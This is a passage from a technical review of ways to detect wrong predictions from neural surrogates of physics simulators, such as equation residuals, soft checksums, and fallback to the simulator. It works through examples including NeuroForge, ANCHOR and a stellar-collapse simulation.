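Training the inverse on true outputs doesn't help detect the surrogate's errors if both models learn from the same samples. On the toy curve, an inverse that joins the 11 samples with straight lines recovers x = 0.25, 0.54 and 1.30 exactly from the surrogate's three wrong outputs.

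## Can physical laws and built-in checks expose a wrong answer?

Symmetry and step-doubling tests compare a surrogate's outputs with one another, so they miss errors that all the outputs share. A physical law provides a check from outside the surrogate. Suppose 10 units of water per second enter a pipe junction, and a surrogate predicts that 5.5 leave through one outlet and 3.7 through the other. If the pipes don't leak or store water, the outflows should total 10, but they total 9.2, so at least one of the predictions is wrong by 0.4 or more.

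This check only tests the total. If the surrogate had predicted 6 and 4 when the true flows were 7 and 3, the total would be right but both flows would be wrong by 1. The check becomes useless if the developer rescales the outputs to match the inflow. The original predictions would then become 5.98 and 4.02, and the total would always be 10, no matter how wrong the split was.

### Inserting a prediction into its equations

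The same idea works for a whole field, such as the temperature along a rod. If the governing equation is D(u) = 0, the user inserts the prediction û and computes what is left over, the residual R = D(û). *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to use the residual as a measure of a surrogate's uncertainty.

Suppose a heat source warms a rod evenly and both ends stay at 0. In suitable units the temperature obeys u″ = −2, and the true answer is u = x(1 − x). On a grid with points 0.25 apart, the usual approximation of u″ is (left − 2 × middle + right) / 0.25².

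| | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Surrogate's temperature | 0.1875 | 0.20 | 0.1875 |
| Residual, u″ + 2 | −0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

The true temperatures give a residual of zero at all three points. The surrogate's 0.05 error at the middle point gives a nonzero residual there and at the neighbouring points.

This check needs the governing equations and the surrogate's output, but not its weights. The output must include every quantity in the equations, so a surrogate that returns one number, such as a laser's threshold current, gives the user no field to insert into them.

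A small residual does not prove that the error is small. If the surrogate returned x(1 − x) + 5, the residual would be zero everywhere, although every temperature would be 5 too high. That field exactly solves a different problem, in which the ends of the rod stay at 5. The user can catch this by also comparing the predicted end temperatures with the ones requested.

Even when the end temperatures are correct, the residual is larger for fine errors than for broad ones of the same size. An error of a·sin(kπx) produces a residual of size (kπ)²a. If a is 0.01, a broad error (k = 1) produces a residual of about 0.1, while a ripple with k = 10 produces one of about 10. A surrogate that makes the whole rod slightly too hot can therefore have a smaller residual than one that is almost exact but slightly noisy.

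### When a residual does limit the error

On the rod, the broad hump is the error with the smallest residual for its size. If the end temperatures are right, the typical error therefore cannot exceed the typical residual divided by π². *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) proves an exact relation for equations of this type. If e is the error, then

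‖∇e‖ = max over φ of |R(φ)| / ‖∇φ‖.

Here φ is any smooth test function, and R(φ) is the residual multiplied by φ and added up over the region. The left-hand side is the size of the error in the slope, and the right-hand side doesn't require the true answer. For suitable linear equations, *Variationally correct operator learning* (2025) shows that an easily computed residual stays within constant factors of the squared error.

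Nonlinear equations can have several solutions, and a small residual doesn't show that the surrogate has found the right one. For example, the equation u² = 2 has the residual u² − 2. A prediction of −1.41 gives a residual of −0.01, but if the user wants the positive root, the prediction is wrong by 2.8. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (Qiu, Dahmen and Chen, 2026) proves that, for several kinds of nonlinear equation, its residual tracks the error near the right solution. The surrogate has to predict the flux (the rate of flow, such as heat flow) along with the temperature, in the format of a finite-element solver.

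In their three tests, on a reacting substance, a fluid in porous rock and a stretched elastic solid, the residual stayed proportional to the error after they subtracted the residual of the solver's own solution. They also tested three common types of surrogate that predict values on a grid. These could have small residuals when computed on the grid but large errors in slopes and fluxes, even when the predicted values were accurate.

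When a prediction is already close, dividing the residual by its slope can estimate the error. For u² = 2 and a prediction of 1.5, the residual u² − 2 is 0.25 and its slope, 2u, is 3, so the estimated error is 0.083. The true error is 0.086. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) does the same for whole fields by solving a linearised version of the equation. The estimate fails if the prediction is far off. From a prediction of 0.1, the same calculation suggests adding 9.95, when the correct change is 1.31.

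*From Theory to Application* (2025), an introduction to neural operators, describes adding such estimates back to the prediction. In one search for the best diffusivity in a material, surrogates corrected this way gave answers within 6% of the one found with the true model. Each correction requires a linear solve, so it takes more computation than the residual alone.

### Which residuals reveal a smeared shock

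A field has no slope at a jump, so there the residual depends on how the user computes it. Burgers' equation, one of the simplest equations that produces shocks, is a convenient example. A stationary shock with u = 1 on its left and u = −1 on its right satisfies

d(u²/2)/dx = 0.

The flux is u²/2. For a smooth field, the slope of the flux equals u·du/dx, so a user could compute either. The table compares the two on a grid with cells of width h, taking each slope from the cells on either side.

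| Predicted values across the shock | Largest residual from d(u²/2)/dx | Largest residual from u·du/dx |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 (correct) | 0 | 1/h |
| 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 | 0.25/h | 0.5/h |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1 | 0.25/h | 0.25/h |

The flux version accepts the correct shock and flags both smeared ones. The other version gives the correct shock the largest residual and the most smeared one the smallest, so an alarm based on it would favour smoothing. A balance over a region containing the whole shock cannot detect smearing, because the flux at both ends is 0.5 however wide the ramp is, so the user has to check the flux cell by cell.

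The flux version would also fail to flag a sharp shock in the wrong place, or a reversed jump from −1 to 1, which is physically impossible. Reference simulators usually smear shocks over a few cells too, so the user should first measure the residual of the simulator's own output and set the alarm threshold above it.

Qiu and colleagues describe a similar failure at the boundaries between materials. In their first test, the conductivity and part of the heat source jump at the edges of sixteen small squares. Their slopes are zero away from the edges, so a residual computed point by point leaves out that part of the source. The residual is zero both for the right temperature field and for the solution of a problem without that part of the source. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the total flux to be continuous across each edge.

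Smoothing can also be too local to raise an average residual much. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026) trained a surrogate on 125 simulated water waves and tested it on waves with sharper crests than any in training. The surrogate rounded off the crests, and its error in the water surface was 5.3 times as large as on waves like those in training, but the average residual was only 1.05 times as large.

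This is probably partly because the surrogate's predictions for familiar waves already leave a relative residual of 0.006 to 0.01, compared with about 0.00001 for the simulator's own solutions, so a little extra at one crest hardly changes the average. The surrogate is a Fourier neural operator, and its frequency cutoff may be why it rounds the crests.

In a second test, on waves smaller than any in training, the residual rose by a factor of 10.6, and for the smallest wave it was half as large as the main terms in the equation. The absolute error in the water surface was no larger than on waves like those in training, but it was large relative to the height of the small waves. A relative residual is therefore useful to someone who needs the shape of a small wave, but it gives a false alarm if they only need its height to the nearest millimetre.

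### NeuroForge: an audit for airflow surrogates

Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, turned the residual into an audit for surrogates that predict steady airflow around wing sections. The surrogate returns the velocity (u, v), the pressure p and the eddy viscosity νₜ, which represents mixing by turbulence, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The audit inserts them into the averaged equations of fluid flow:

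- r₁ = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, the pipe-junction rule applied to each cell;
- r₂ = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − (ν + νₜ)∇²u, the balance of forces along the wing, where ν is the air's own viscosity;
- r₃, the same balance in the other direction.

Each prediction's score is the average size of these residuals over the field. A second map adds a penalty for violating the boundary conditions, combines the result with the surrogate's uncertainty, and colours each cell green, yellow or red. Eddy viscosity makes up about 84% of the total viscosity in the test data, so a user whose surrogate returns only velocity and pressure couldn't reproduce the audit. The audit takes 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the prediction and about 25 minutes on 16 processor cores for the original simulation.

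#### How well the score ranks predictions

Jabbary and Ghanavati tested the score on three kinds of network using AirfRANS, a public set of wing simulations, and on a fourth network using DeepCFD, which covers slower flow around blunt shapes. They left the largest DeepCFD shapes out of training.

| Network | Test data | Rank correlation between residual and error |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Wings | 0.40 |
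| Transolver, an attention network | Wings | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | Wings | 0.85 |
| Fourier neural operator | Blunt shapes | 0.77 |

The correlation was positive every time, but a high correlation does not mean the surrogate is good. Jabbary and Ghanavati suggest that MeshGraphNet's correlation is high partly because its errors vary widely, which makes them easier to rank.

For Transolver, five trained networks were averaged, and the test was to identify the 20 of 200 predictions with the largest errors. The residual had an AUROC of 0.87, the spread among the five networks 0.89, and the two combined 0.91. These differences are small for a test with only 20 bad predictions, but the residual takes much less computation because an ensemble requires five networks. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the largest residuals achieved 67% of the error reduction that a perfect ranking would have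 given, and rejecting by the combined score achieved 91%.

The audit was much worse at showing where in the field a prediction was wrong. The cell-by-cell correlation between residual and error was only 0.17, and averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 cells raised it to 0.32. The residual also leaves out the cells next to the wing, where large errors are common. It is therefore better suited to identifying bad predictions than to finding a small smoothed feature.

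Training a surrogate to have a small residual can make the residual a worse detector. When Jabbary and Ghanavati removed the residual penalty from the Fourier neural operator's training loss, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.61, and the errors in velocity and pressure away from the wing fell. With the penalty, the correlation was 0.31 on wing angles outside the training range, so the warning was weakest on one of the shifts where a user would need it. A buyer should ask whether the developer trained on the residual.

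#### Why a wrong field can score better than the truth

A prediction that air moves at the same speed everywhere, as if the wing were not there, has a residual of exactly zero because all its slopes are zero. The true field had an average residual of 0.19 across the 200 test wings, because the grid is too coarse for the thin layer of air next to the wing and the audit leaves out a small term in the equations. In 160 of the 200 cases, an over-smoothed prediction from one of the networks also had a smaller residual than the true field.

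The paper's main theorem describes the consequences. Let e be the prediction's error, r* the residual of the true field, and L the matrix that describes how the residual responds to small errors. Then, for small errors,

R ≈ r* + Le.

In one dimension, suppose the true answer has a residual of r* = 0.2 and L = 2. A prediction with an error of −0.1 then has a residual of zero, so it looks perfect, and an error of −0.2 gives a residual of the same size as the true answer's. In general, the field with the smallest residual can differ from the truth by up to ‖r*‖/σ, where σ is the smallest nonzero factor by which L scales an error. Errors around this size or smaller are hard to detect because r* dominates the residual. Much larger errors outweigh r*, so ranking predictions by residual works fairly well.

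Some errors don't affect the residual, however large they are. For example, adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere changes none of its slopes, so the residual stays the same.

Jabbary and Ghanavati found that a penalty for air moving at the wing's surface did not rule out the uniform flow, whatever weight they gave it. Their cells are wider than the slow layer next to the wing, so even the true field has moving air in the cells the penalty covers. A finer grid aligned with the wing might give a different result.

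#### The acceptance gate and the error bars

NeuroForge also has a second network that corrects predictions. On Transolver it reduced the squared errors in velocity and pressure by 8–25%, but on the weaker Fourier network it increased some of them. An optional gate accepts a correction only if the residual does not rise. If it rises, the gate halves the correction and tries again, up to four times.

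In 600 tests on the corrected Transolver, the gate accepted a full or reduced correction 99.8% of the time, and the true error fell in 89% of cases, by a median of 5.8%. These tests applied one gated step afterwards because the standard version of the software does not use the gate with this correction network.

Reducing the residual is still a poor way to find a better answer. When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied the correction three times to one Fourier network, the squared error in the velocity fell from 3.9 to 2.3 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. They explain the earlier successes of residual-based correction by noting that the true field in those problems has almost no residual.

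The residual ranks predictions but does not measure how large their errors are. To estimate error size, NeuroForge uses conformal error bars of ±qσ, where σ is the surrogate's own uncertainty and q comes from past errors. When σ came from five networks, the bars covered 90% of the true pressures on average over 20 random splits of the data, matching the target. Dropout gave the same coverage, but its σ was almost zero, so q was over a billion and the bars had nearly the same width everywhere.

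Correcting a prediction changes its errors, so a developer has to calibrate the error bars on the corrected field. In a small test on 15 cases, error bars calibrated on the raw predictions covered only 78% of the corrected pressures. Recalibrating them on the corrected field raised coverage to 83%, still short of 90%.

#### Claims that the controls overturned

Several of the paper's controls contradicted its own earlier claims or a natural reading of the results.

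| Claim or expectation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction improves the ranking of wings by lift, from 0.924 to 0.958 | Three training runs instead of one | The ranking was already 0.987 without correction and 0.986 with it |
| The gate would reject nearly every correction | 1,200 measured steps | It rejected one of the 600 corrections on the main system |
| The correction network works because it receives the residual as an input | The same network with zeros in place of the residual, trained five times | The version with zeros did as well or slightly better |
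| A bright ring of residual around an unfamiliar shape marks where the prediction fails | Wings that the surrogate predicts well | They have the same ring |

The ring appeared when the wing surrogate was tested on a cylinder. After adjusting for air speed, the residual far from the cylinder was still about seven times as large as for the wings, so in this one example its overall size did reveal the unfamiliar shape.

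NeuroForge has only a placeholder for sending flagged cases to a conventional solver, whereas ANCHOR, by Roy and colleagues, switches to such a solver when a residual-based error estimate gets too high.

### Soft checksums

A developer can also build an artificial relation into a surrogate's outputs and check that it holds. A checksum is a number calculated from a message's contents and sent with it, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and detect corruption. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, gave a surrogate one extra output and trained that output to match a function of the others, such as their sum. If the ordinary outputs are 2, 3 and 5 and the extra one is 10.1, the mismatch is 0.1. On an unfamiliar input, the surrogate might return 4, 1 and 6 with an extra output of 17, and the mismatch of 6 would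 raise an alarm.

Let y be the true outputs, ŷ the predicted ones, C the checksum function and Ĉ the extra output. The training loss has up to four terms, each averaged over a batch of examples.

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | (y − ŷ)² | Makes the ordinary outputs accurate |
| Checksum | (C(y) − Ĉ)² | Makes the extra output match the true checksum |
| Familiar | 0.01 × (C(ŷ) − Ĉ)² | Makes the outputs agree with one another on training inputs |
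| Unfamiliar | 0.01 / [(C(ŷ) − Ĉ)² + a tiny constant] | Makes them disagree on inputs outside the training range |

The last term needs no true answers because it uses only the surrogate's outputs. Lauer and colleagues computed it at random points 20–25% outside the box formed by the training ranges.

Lauer and colleagues tested a surrogate for part of Cretin, a code that calculates how hot matter absorbs radiation in simulations of fusion experiments. Cretin can take 10% to 90% of a simulation's running time. The surrogate receives the electron density, the temperature and a radiation spectrum in 85 frequency bands, and returns the absorption in each band. They divided the plane of density and temperature with a line, trained the surrogate on one side and treated the other as out of distribution (OOD). They set the alarm so that 99% of familiar validation cases passed, then counted the OOD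 cases it missed.

| Terms in the loss | Missed with a sum | Missed with a sine of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and checksum | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Also familiar | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Also unfamiliar | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| All four | 13.6% | 7.3% |

The term for familiar inputs made detection worse. Lauer and colleagues suggest that it conflicts with the checksum term, because one pulls the extra output towards the checksum of the true values and the other towards the checksum of the predicted values.

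Another likely reason is that the network can satisfy a sum without learning anything about the data. If its last layer is linear, the weights of the extra output can equal the sum of the other outputs' weights. The extra output then matches the sum of the others on every input, familiar or not, so the check can never flag an error. The familiar term encourages this shortcut, whereas a sine makes it harder to learn.

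The miss rates are probably too low, because Lauer and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the same OOD data they used to score it. They also did not compare the method with an ensemble or a distance check. If their dividing line is straight, a convex hull around the training densities and temperatures would have flagged every OOD case. However, they found that larger mismatches went with larger prediction errors on the OOD data, and a hull check does not indicate the size of the error. They planned to compare the method with other detectors and to test several checksums at once, but no follow-up study appears to have been published.

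A nonlinear checksum can help on the toy curve. Suppose a surrogate is trained to output both y and y², and it joins the 11 samples of each with straight lines.

| Query x | Surrogate's y | Its square | Second output | Mismatch | Error in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 2.10 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 0.02 | 0 |
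| 1.30 | 2.30 | 5.29 | 5.17 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

An alarm threshold of 0.1 catches the smoothed jump at x = 0.54 and the error at x = 1.3 and accepts both correct predictions, but it misses the dip. The mismatch at x = 1.3 depends only on the distance from the last sample, so it would be the same if the true curve had continued without a jump.

The same idea should help when a surrogate averages over several possible outcomes. The first output then tends towards the average of y, and the second towards the average of y². The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance of the outcomes, so the mismatch grows where the outcomes differ more. Lauer and colleagues did not test this.

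A tenth of all queries between 0 and 1 fall on the toy surrogate's ramp, so an alarm threshold that lets 99% of familiar queries pass would be about 0.30, and the alarm would miss the error at x = 0.54. As with conformal error bars, a developer should first check the familiar cases with the largest alarm values.

A checksum has to be part of the surrogate's training, so someone who buys a finished black box can't add one. They can still check whether its predictions satisfy a relation that the real outputs must obey. Lauer and colleagues point out that a surrogate for chemical reactions may not need the extra checksum output, because its predictions should already conserve mass.

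## Does it pay to send flagged inputs back to the simulator?

When a detector flags a prediction, the user can discard it without replacing it, run the reference simulator on the same input and use that result instead (fallback), or use the simulator's result and also retrain the surrogate on it.

Discarding flagged inputs takes no computing time, and it may be the only choice when the simulator is too slow to help, as in a robot's controller. In a design search, though, it removes every flagged design, including good ones flagged only because they were unfamiliar. Sending them back to the simulator avoids this loss but gives up part of the speed that justified the surrogate.

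### The arithmetic for separate queries

Ben Braiek and colleagues give a formula for the speed-up of a surrogate with fallback, compared with simulating everything:

speed-up = T_o / (T_d + p·T_s + (1 − p)·T_o).

Here T_o, T_s and T_d are the times the simulator, surrogate and detector take for one query. Every query goes through the detector, then a share p goes to the surrogate and the remaining 1 − p goes to the simulator.

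If the surrogate and the detector took no time, the formula would reduce to 1/(1 − p). Keeping 95% of queries on the surrogate therefore limits the gain to 20 times, however fast the surrogate is. Verrinder and Markham's laser surrogate searched a million designs in two minutes. If a detector had sent 5% of them back to the simulator, those 50,000 runs would have taken nearly 12 days. A thousandfold gain would require keeping at least 99.9% of queries on the surrogate.

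False alarms limit the speed-up as much as correct ones, because every flagged query sent back takes a simulator run. In the invented example of 1,000 queries used earlier to explain detector scores, the lower threshold flagged 135 queries, which limits the speed-up to 7.4 times, and the higher one flagged 44, which limits it to 23 times. SmOOD flagged about 7% of the time-to-climb designs, and its measured speed-up of 14 times is almost exactly 1/0.07.

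Falling back to the simulator corrects only the errors that the detector catches. SmOOD caught 93% of the bad time-to-climb predictions, but sending the flagged designs to the simulator reduced the typical error by only 45%, because many moderately wrong predictions went unflagged.

The formula leaves out the simulations that a developer has to run before the surrogate exists. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) calculates how many queries a surrogate must answer to repay them, which is approximately

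N_train + t_train / T_o,

where N_train is the number of training simulations and t_train is the training time. With fallback, each query saves only a share p of a simulator run, so the number has to be divided by p.

For Bombardier's time-to-climb surrogate, the developers used 2,259 simulated designs for training and validation, and the search for good network settings took almost 23 hours. The simulator needs about 5.4 seconds per design, so it could have run about 15,000 designs in that time. With 93% of designs staying on the surrogate, the surrogate starts to save time overall after about 18,600 queries. Bombardier's engineers considered the effort worthwhile because they can reuse one surrogate in many design studies.

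#### Sending back fewer queries

An engineer often needs to know only whether a value is above or below a limit. Suppose a part may bend by at most 10 millimetres. A prediction of 6 ± 2 is enough to accept the part, despite the wide error bar, but a prediction of 9 ± 2 is not, because its range extends past the limit. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) sends an input to the simulator only when the error bar crosses the limit. It also makes the error bars narrowest for predictions near the limit, where a narrow bar is most likely to show which side the value is on.

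On several scientific and engineering datasets, this method sent 14–75% fewer inputs to the simulator than standard conformal prediction with the same coverage target. If the standard method sent back 5% of inputs, these reductions would raise the maximum speed-up from 20 times to between 23 and 80 times.

The method has the same weakness as conformal error bars. If the rule is that y must stay above 0, it would accept the toy surrogate's prediction of 0.25 ± 0.2 in the dip because that whole range is above 0, although the true value there is −0.75.

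Lakshmanan and Chopra send back the whole simulation, even though a step-doubling score shows where in a field the surrogate's predictions disagree. A solver computes each cell from its neighbours, so simulating one region alone would require special code to join it to the surrogate's prediction around it. The surrogate's output in each cell also depends on a wide surrounding area, so an error in one region can come from outside it. By default, Lakshmanan and Chopra keep 75% of simulations on the surrogate, which limits the speed-up to four times.

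### Errors that feed back

When queries are separate, a missed error spoils one answer. In a closed loop, its effect can last for the rest of the run.

The total error grows faster when the errors at each step have the same sign. Suppose a surrogate is wrong by 0.01% at each step and the system neither damps nor magnifies the errors. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total after 10,000 steps is typically about 1%. If they all have the same sign, the total is about 100%. The error at each step is equally small in both cases, so a detector that examines steps one at a time may not flag any.

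### ANCHOR: calling the solver when errors build up

Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, address this by accumulating evidence over many steps. Their detector uses the residual of the governing equation. A neural operator advances the simulation, and at each step ANCHOR does the following:

1. Compute the residual and divide its size by the size of the field, which gives r̂.
2. Update a running average, η = a·r̂ + (1 − a)·η_previous, where a is a weight between 0 and 1.
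3. If η exceeds a threshold, let the numerical solver take a fixed number of steps (10, for example), then return control to the surrogate.

Suppose a is 0.1, the threshold is 0.12, and r̂ has been steady at 0.05. If r̂ jumps to 0.2 for a single step, η rises only to 0.065 and nothing happens. If r̂ stays at 0.2, η passes the threshold after six steps.

In one test on Burgers' equation, the running average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error, compared with 0.910 for r̂ itself and 0.744 for the raw residual. Each correlation is between two curves from one simulation. Both the running average and the true error tend to rise throughout a run, so a high correlation is easy to achieve and doesn't show that the average can be used to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

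Roy and colleagues tested only dissipative systems, in which the field fades over time, as heat does in a cooling block. With a fixed threshold, ANCHOR called the solver too late in the later part of a run. They therefore use a threshold that shrinks,

u_max · exp(−u_max) · exp(−γt),

where u_max is the largest value in the starting field and γ sets how fast the threshold falls. The first two factors have a drawback, because they depend on the units of measurement. A field with a peak of 1 gets a starting threshold of 0.37. The same field in units ten times smaller has a peak of 10 and gets 0.00045, although r̂ is unchanged. A user would have to choose the scale as well as a and γ.

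#### Results on six equations

The surrogates learned from the first third to two-thirds of each simulation and then had to predict the rest. The table compares ANCHOR with the surrogate alone and, using two timed runs per equation, with the solver alone.

| Equation | Speed-up over the solver | Reduction in the surrogate's peak error |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, one dimension | 0.7–1.0 | 35–76%, depending on γ |
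| Burgers, two dimensions | 1.6–1.9 | About 80% |
| Allen–Cahn (an alloy separating into phases) | 3.1–3.2 | 33% |
| Cahn–Hilliard (separation that conserves the total) | 1.4–1.5 | About 75% |
| Navier–Stokes (viscous flow) | 1.8 | 67% |
| Heat in an L-shaped block | 2.5–2.6 | About 55% |

On the one-dimensional equation, ANCHOR was no faster than the solver, which needed only 0.15 seconds. On Navier–Stokes, the solver took 1,488 seconds and the surrogate alone took 0.9, a speed-up of about 1,700 times. Falling back to the solver reduced that speed-up to 1.8 times. The surrogate and the error estimate together took about a second, so the solver must still have been doing about 55% of its usual work.

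Raising γ improves accuracy but reduces speed. On the Allen–Cahn equation, γ = 1 reduced peak error by 13% with one solver burst, while γ = 20 reduced it by 57% with eight.

The type of surrogate also mattered. The networks in the table estimate how fast the field is changing, and a standard numerical formula then computes the next state from that rate. When Roy and colleagues used networks that predict the next state directly, ANCHOR reduced the error but did not stop it from growing.

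### A collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda tried fallback in August 2026 in the collapsing-star simulation mentioned earlier, with much worse results. Their networks replaced the routine that computes how neutrinos exchange energy with matter, which runs once per grid cell at every time step and solves its equations by repeated approximation. The routine looked like a good target because it takes longer per call than any other physics routine in the code and its solver supplies exact training data.

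#### A ceiling of 1.2 times

The most expensive routine per call can still account for little of the total running time. When Thümmler and Kuroda timed every part of the code, the neutrino routine took 16.9% of the time on the processors that set the pace of the simulation. If a routine takes a share f of the running time, making it instantaneous speeds up the program by

1/(1 − f),

a rule known as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.169 the limit is 1.2 times, for a surrogate that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. They had earlier planned on a limit of about 2.7, because they had treated the time per call as if it were a share of the total.

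One of their networks was 5.8 times faster per call than the solver. By the same reasoning, it should have made the simulation 1.16 times faster, but each step took 0.296 seconds with the network and 0.318 with the solver, which they regard as a tie. Removing work from the slowest processors helps only until another group becomes the slowest. They estimate that sharing the work more evenly between processors would make the code 1.13 to 1.40 times faster without any surrogate.

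#### Held-out accuracy did not identify the best network

A network with a held-out R² of 0.98 crashed the simulation within two steps. One cause was the energy of the matter, which changes so little that the recorded change was exactly zero in 59% of steps. The network's error in predicting this change was about 5,500 times the typical change, and this error made the density collapse. Computing the energy from the network's other outputs, using the solver's physical formula, extended the run from 2 steps to 102.

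The near-zero correlation between held-out error and survival, mentioned earlier for fourteen networks, appeared only after Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for network family. Before that, networks with larger errors seemed to survive longer (rank correlation +0.73). This was because networks trained on only the two densest cells had larger errors and longer runs than those trained on 128 cells across the star. Within each of these two families, held-out error did not reliably predict survival.

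Held-out error was a poor guide to how long a network would run before crashing. Two versions of one network had held-out errors that differed by 3%, but one lasted 56 steps and the other 397. With the same weights, one network ran past 2,000 steps using one implementation of its arithmetic and crashed at step 293 using another, although the two implementations agreed to about 15 decimal places on each call.

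#### When does a detector save time?

To stop the crashes, Thümmler and Kuroda added a detector that measures each cell's Mahalanobis distance from the training data and sends distant cells to the exact solver. Each cell can go back separately, unlike in Lakshmanan and Chopra's simulations, because the routine doesn't use values from neighbouring cells.

Whether this saves time depends on three quantities. Let the solver's time for one cell be 1, the detector's time g, the network's time r, and the share of cells sent back d. Every cell pays for the detector, a share d pays for the solver, and the rest pay for the network, so the average cost per cell is

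g + d + (1 − d)r.

The detector breaks even when this equals 1, the cost of using the solver for every cell. Expanding the bracket gives g + d + r − dr = 1, so d(1 − r) = 1 − g − r, and the break-even share is

d = (1 − g − r) / (1 − r).

This is the equation in the paper. The runtime share f does not appear in it, because f only determines how much the whole simulation gains or loses. The speed-up of the whole simulation is

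S = 1 / (1 − f·[1 − (g + d + (1 − d)r)]).

If the surrogate replaces the whole calculation, f is 1 and this becomes Ben Braiek and colleagues' formula, with d in place of 1 − p.

The network's cost r was 0.17. The table gives the break-even share for three versions of the detector.

| Detector | Cost g | Break-even share of cells sent back |
|---|---|---|
| As used in the simulation | 0.391 | 53% |
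| Compiled with faster settings | 0.153 | 82% |
| Simplified to ignore correlations between inputs | 0.016 | 98% |

Thümmler and Kuroda first estimated g at 0.031 from a separate timing test, but this estimate was too low by a factor of 12.7. The test used faster compiler settings than the simulation and left out part of the calculation.

The detector sent back 96.8% to 99.7% of cells. At 96.8%, the average time per cell was 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17 = 1.36, so the routine took 36% longer. The formula then gives a speed-up of 0.96 before the star's core rebounds (f = 0.119) and 0.94 afterwards (f = 0.169), so both phases run slower.

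Even a detector that took no time would have made the simulation only about 0.3% faster. If the detector in use had sent back only 5% of cells, the gain would still have been just 7%, because the routine takes up such a small part of the total run time.

#### Why it sent back nearly every cell

Without a detector, the network steered the simulation into states that never occur in a real collapse. These states were 73 times further from the training data than real states are from one another, and their entropy reached 62, compared with a true maximum of 7.8. Thümmler and Kuroda conclude that a correctly working detector must reject nearly all such states, however good the network is. For two networks whose runs differed fourfold in length, 98.1% and 99.7% of cells were sent back to the simulator. A detector based on ensemble disagreement separated bad states from good ones better (AUROC 0.96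 instead of 0.91) but still sent back 94% of cells.

This explanation fits runs driven by the network better than runs with fallback, where the solver computes almost every cell. If a similar share of cells were flagged in a solver-only run, the cause would be the detector's threshold rather than the network's drift.

#### A run that never crashed and was still wrong

Fallback kept the simulation running. To test whether it was also accurate, Thümmler and Kuroda ran two simulations from the same state for 6,000 steps, one with the solver alone and one with the detector. The detector sent 99.88% of cells to the solver and left the other 0.12% to the network.

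For about 600 steps, the densities at the centre of the star agreed to within 0.2%. The difference then grew linearly, by about 0.0037% per step, and reached −19.9% at step 6,000. Errors of that size with random signs would have added up to about 0.3%, but the network's errors had the same sign and the solver did not correct them.

The detector's AUROC was 0.996 for large errors but only 0.66 for the small ones that accumulate, which helps explain this result. The comparison covers one pair of runs and stops before the core rebounds, so how the density error behaves later in the collapse is unknown.

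### Why ANCHOR saved time and the stellar detector did not

In ANCHOR the surrogate replaces the entire time step, so f is 1 and Amdahl's law sets no limit on the speedup. The neutrino routine is a small part of a larger code. Thümmler and Kuroda found no published case in which replacing a minor routine like this had measurably sped up a whole simulation. The clearest success they cite is by Fan and colleagues (2022), who used networks to replace the nuclear reaction calculations in a different stellar code. Those calculations took 59.5% of the running time, and the networks made them just over three times faster. By Amdahl's law that would speed up the whole code by about 1.7 times, though Fan and colleagues did not report a running time for the whole code.

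The physical systems also treat errors differently. For their dissipative equations, Roy and colleagues derive a limit on the error e at each step:

e_next ≤ ρ·e + (new error), with ρ less than 1.

If each step multiplies the existing error by ρ = 0.95 and the surrogate adds 0.01 per step, the error levels off at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Ten solver steps, which add almost no new error, then reduce it to 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.12. If ρ were 1, the error would grow by 0.01 at every surrogate step and the solver would leave it unchanged, because even an exact solver that starts from a wrong state computes only what follows from that state.

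Roy and colleagues credit the drop in error after each burst to the solver's accurate estimate of how fast the field is changing, but the damping probably causes much of it. Their formula covers only the part of the error that varies across the region, so a uniform offset might persist. They leave chaotic systems, in which small errors grow, to future work.

The density error in the star behaved more like the case with ρ = 1. Thümmler and Kuroda also tried running the true solver for one step at regular intervals, which is close to ANCHOR's bursts. Even with one solver step in every 50, the simulation crashed near step 557, about where it crashed without the solver. By then the error had spread through the whole state, and they estimate that the solver would have to run about every third step, which would use up the time saved.

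Detection time also differed. ANCHOR's error estimate took 0.1 seconds of an 817-second Navier–Stokes run, whereas the stellar detector took 39% as long as the solver it was meant to avoid running. A developer can measure f, g and r before building a detector and estimate d from a short trial run.

### Retraining during the run

Each fallback to the simulator gives a true answer for an input where the surrogate's prediction was doubtful, so the result is useful training data. Bombardier's engineers suggested storing the flagged designs and retraining after each design study. Refitting the weights took about two minutes at most, since the slow step had been the search for network settings.

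A simulation can also retrain its surrogate as it runs. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (Abdulah, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2026) does this for the growth of a thin crystal film, of a type used in solar cells, from a jet of vapour. One solver computes the gas flow through the reactor. A second, which can be thousands of times slower, simulates individual atoms landing on, moving across and leaving the surface. Connecting the two directly would mean running the atomic simulation at every surface point and every time step.

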